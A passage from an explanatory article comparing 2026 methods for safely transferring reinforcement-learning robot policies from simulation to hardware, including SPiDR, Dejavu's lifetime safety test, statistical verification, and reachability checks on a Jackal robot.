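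These results depend on $\lambda$, which the researchers tuned on the robots. They recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowering $\lambda$ over real trials until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial should then be safe, and later trials recover performance. But if $\lambda$ starts too low, an engineer will find out only when the robot exceeds its budget.

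Simpler remedies failed. Training the car with a smaller budget, or even zero, lowered its cost on hardware, but not by enough. In simulation, domain randomisation still went over budget when the range of throttle strengths was made four times as wide.

### A safety test before every update

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) assumes that the real system already runs under a safe baseline policy. Its method, Dejavu, decides whether a candidate policy trained in simulation may replace the baseline, using only recordings of the baseline running on the real system. The method needs no bound on the gap between simulation and hardware.

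Dejavu weights each recorded command by the probability that the candidate would choose it, divided by the baseline's probability of choosing it. Suppose the baseline brakes in half of its encounters with obstacles and the candidate would brake in 60%. Braking gets a weight of 1.2 and not braking gets 0.8. If every encounter without braking carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty in the recordings is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.4, which is the average penalty the candidate would receive, although it has never controlled the robot.

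Dejavu uses the weighted costs to compute an upper confidence limit on the candidate's expected cost, and deploys the candidate only if that limit is within the permitted cost. The calculation stays valid no matter how often engineers check it, so they can stop collecting data as soon as a candidate passes.

Every test has some chance of passing an unsafe candidate, and over many updates these chances add up. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total failure probability among all future tests. In the simplest version, successive tests get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the total, so the shares never exceed the whole. The experiments allowed 7.5% for all the tests together and 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe. This gives a guarantee that, with a probability of at least 90%, no deployed policy has an expected cost above the limit, however many updates follow.

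"Lifetime" here refers to the sequence of updates. The proof assumes that the real system's dynamics never change, so it doesn't cover worn bearings or an ageing battery. Single runs can exceed the limit because the guarantee applies only to expected cost. The guarantee still holds with a poor simulator, but more candidates fail the test or need more data to pass.

The proof's weakest assumption is that a cap on the weights never takes effect. Dejavu multiplies the weights together over a run, and because the product can become enormous, the method caps it at about 2.7. When the cap takes effect, the method underestimates the cost, which is the dangerous kind of error. On a simulated running robot, the cap removed a fifth of the weight on average. If it removed that much at every step, the estimate could be up to 20 too low, against a cost limit of 5. The actual error was probably much smaller,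 since Dejavu kept to its failure budget on all three test tasks, but the guarantee doesn't strictly apply when the cap takes effect.

Tangri and Calliess did not test the method on a physical machine. Their "production" system for the running robot was a second simulator with different motor strength, mass and damping. The method used 9.57 million steps of production data on that task, which would take about 53 hours to collect at 50 commands per second. A warehouse robot in daily use could supply that much data, but a palm-sized drone hardly could. SPiDR also stayed safe in these experiments, but it earned less reward than Dejavu, and its $\lambda$ needed tuning for each task with trial runs in the production simulator.

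### Statistical verification on a real cart-pole and quadrotor

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate between training a policy and trying to prove it wrong:

1. Compute a linear controller and a small region of starting states from which a linear model proves it safe.
2. Train a neural network with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that do best over whole trials.
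3. Simulate the network from random starting states in the region. If it breaks a limit or performs worse than claimed, add that trial to the training set and train again.
4. Once it passes, enlarge the region and repeat until no further enlargement succeeds.

The final certificate gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of trials break a limit or fall short of the claimed performance. In a test of fixed length, 459 successes in a row would support that claim. The certificate covers only the simulated robot, starting in that region under the simulated disturbances.

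The final region was 6.14 times the size of the initial one for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. In both cases, the region grew by about 57% along each axis on average. The ratios differ because the quadrotor has twelve states and the cart-pole four.

The quadrotor simulator was adapted from safe-control-gym. In simulation, the verified policies broke no limits in the enlarged regions, while four versions of SAC broke them in 7% to 20% of cart-pole trials and 15% to 54% of quadrotor trials. The researchers then ran only the verified policies and the linear controller on real equipment, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it.

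In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to very small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. They also tried residual policies, in which the network only corrects the output of a fixed linear controller. Neither paper gives a violation rate on hardware, so the table also describes how the robots behaved.

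| Policy | Violations in simulation | Violation rate on hardware | Behaviour on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, Curcio and colleagues, trained with noise | 0% | not reported | settled in 1.2 to 1.7 s, with and without the fan |
| Quadrotor, Curcio and colleagues, trained with noise | 0% | not reported | completed the course, with and without the fan |
| Cart-pole, Cao and colleagues, network alone | 0% | not reported | stable at 50 and 100 commands per second |
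| Cart-pole, Cao and colleagues, residual | 0% | not reported | slight oscillation at 50 commands per second, sustained at 100 |
| Quadrotor, Cao and colleagues, network alone | 0% | not reported | completed the course |
| Quadrotor, Cao and colleagues, residual | 0% | not reported | crashed at both 50 and 100 commands per second |

The crashes show that a safety certificate obtained in a simulator can fail completely on hardware. In the drone manufacturer's more detailed simulator, the residual policy had outperformed the network alone. Cao and colleagues blame the fixed linear controller, which relies on an approximate model, because training the network does not correct the errors in that model. The linear controller also failed on the real quadrotor in the fan tests, although it was mathematically proven safe for its own model.

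Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the verified region to judge whether a policy is ready for hardware. Policies from the first stage of training had passed the same 1% test on a smaller region. One of them failed to stabilise the cart-pole, and neither of the two quadrotor policies completed the course in the detailed simulator, possibly because the task took them outside that region. These failures support the idea, but they come from a handful of policies.

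The verified limits can also be wider than the flight space. They allow the quadrotor to be up to 4 metres either side of the origin, a range of 8 metres, but it flew in a cage 4 metres wide, so it could hit the net without breaking a verified limit.

The small networks are useful because slow computation can make a controller unsafe. They occupy 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes. On a 128 MHz microcontroller, they computed a command in 10 to 259 microseconds, at most 2.6% of the time available, and the computation time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds. These tests ran on a separate board, not on the processors that controlled the two robots. Cao and colleagues verify the small network itself, because shrinking a large network after training, as engineers often do, produces a different policy that the original certificate doesn't cover.

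### Reachability verification and 500 runs of a Jackal

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that uses a laser scanner to steer a wheeled robot between obstacles. Training limits the average cost of the worst 10% of runs instead of the average over all runs, so nine good runs can't make up for one very bad one.

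After training, they check each state that the robot visited:

1. Assume that every input to the network could be wrong by up to 0.01.
2. Compute bounds on the speed and turning commands that the network could give for any such input.
3. Try nine combinations of the lowest, middle and highest commands, and simulate the robot's motion for one control step.
4. Count the state as safe if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine cases.

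The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass the test. Only the bounds on the commands are guaranteed. He et al. state that the rest is tested only on samples, and that this does not prove the moving robot is safe.

They then ran the policy on a Clearpath Jackal in 500 real trials.

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
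| Safe states in successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safe states in collision runs | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Safe states overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Collisions rose almost fivefold while the safety rate stayed the same, because the first figure counts runs and the second counts states. A robot that crashes has usually passed through many safe states on the way. If all runs were equally long, and the 2% that neither succeeded nor crashed resembled the successes, the overall rate would be

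$$0.92\times 99.9\% + 0.08\times 91.0\% \approx 99.2\%$$

The check also leaves out some likely causes of the crashes. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate partly to sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands. The check allows for only a small sensor error, assumes that the wheels respond immediately, and looks only one step ahead. A delayed command can therefore cause a collision without lowering the safety rate much. The 8% collision rate is more important than the safety rate for someone deciding whether to use the robot.

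The true increase in collisions may be smaller than it looks. He and colleagues used ten fixed pairs of start and goal positions in simulation, so the 1.7% collision rate may come from a single collision in a few dozen runs.

The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, an arena with cylindrical obstacles. The trials tested the policy with real sensors and motors, and on a different robot from the simulated TurtleBot3 it had trained on. They did not test it in unfamiliar layouts, around people walking, or near objects that a laser scanner misses, such as a tabletop above its beam.

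### Who supplies the bound, and what the margin costs

| Method | Where the allowance for the gap comes from | What happens if it is wrong | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | the engineer's choice of simulated variants and $\lambda$ | real cost can exceed the budget | more cautious behaviour, real trials to tune $\lambda$ |
| Dejavu | no bound needed; uses recordings of a safe baseline | a poor simulator only delays updates, but changed dynamics or capped weights can void the guarantee | millions of real steps |
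| Statistical verification | the simulator and the disturbances its designer adds | a certified policy can crash | heavy computation |
| Reachability verification | the engineer's limit on sensor error | the safety rate stays high while collisions rise | small networks only, about 2.5 s of checking per state |

Only Dejavu checks the candidate against data from the system it will run on. The other guarantees, like that of a predictive safety filter, depend on a person's estimate of how wrong the simulator could be.

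The loss of performance was often small. Training with noise lowered the cart-pole's guaranteed return by less than 1% in simulation and didn't lower the quadrotor's. On the real quadrotor, the noise-trained policy flew more accurately but took longer to finish. In the simulated navigation task, the most cautious setting also had the highest success rate, since a robot that avoids obstacles is more likely to reach its goal. SPiDR can reduce performance more where the variants predict different outcomes for commands that are safe in reality, because the policy then gives up reward without making the robot safer.

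Tangri and Calliess point out that the methods can be combined, for instance by using SPiDR to train the candidate policies that Dejavu tests. But Dejavu can't approve a robot's first policy, because it needs recordings from a policy that is already running safely. For a first flight, engineers still have to rely on a trusted conventional controller or an assumed bound.
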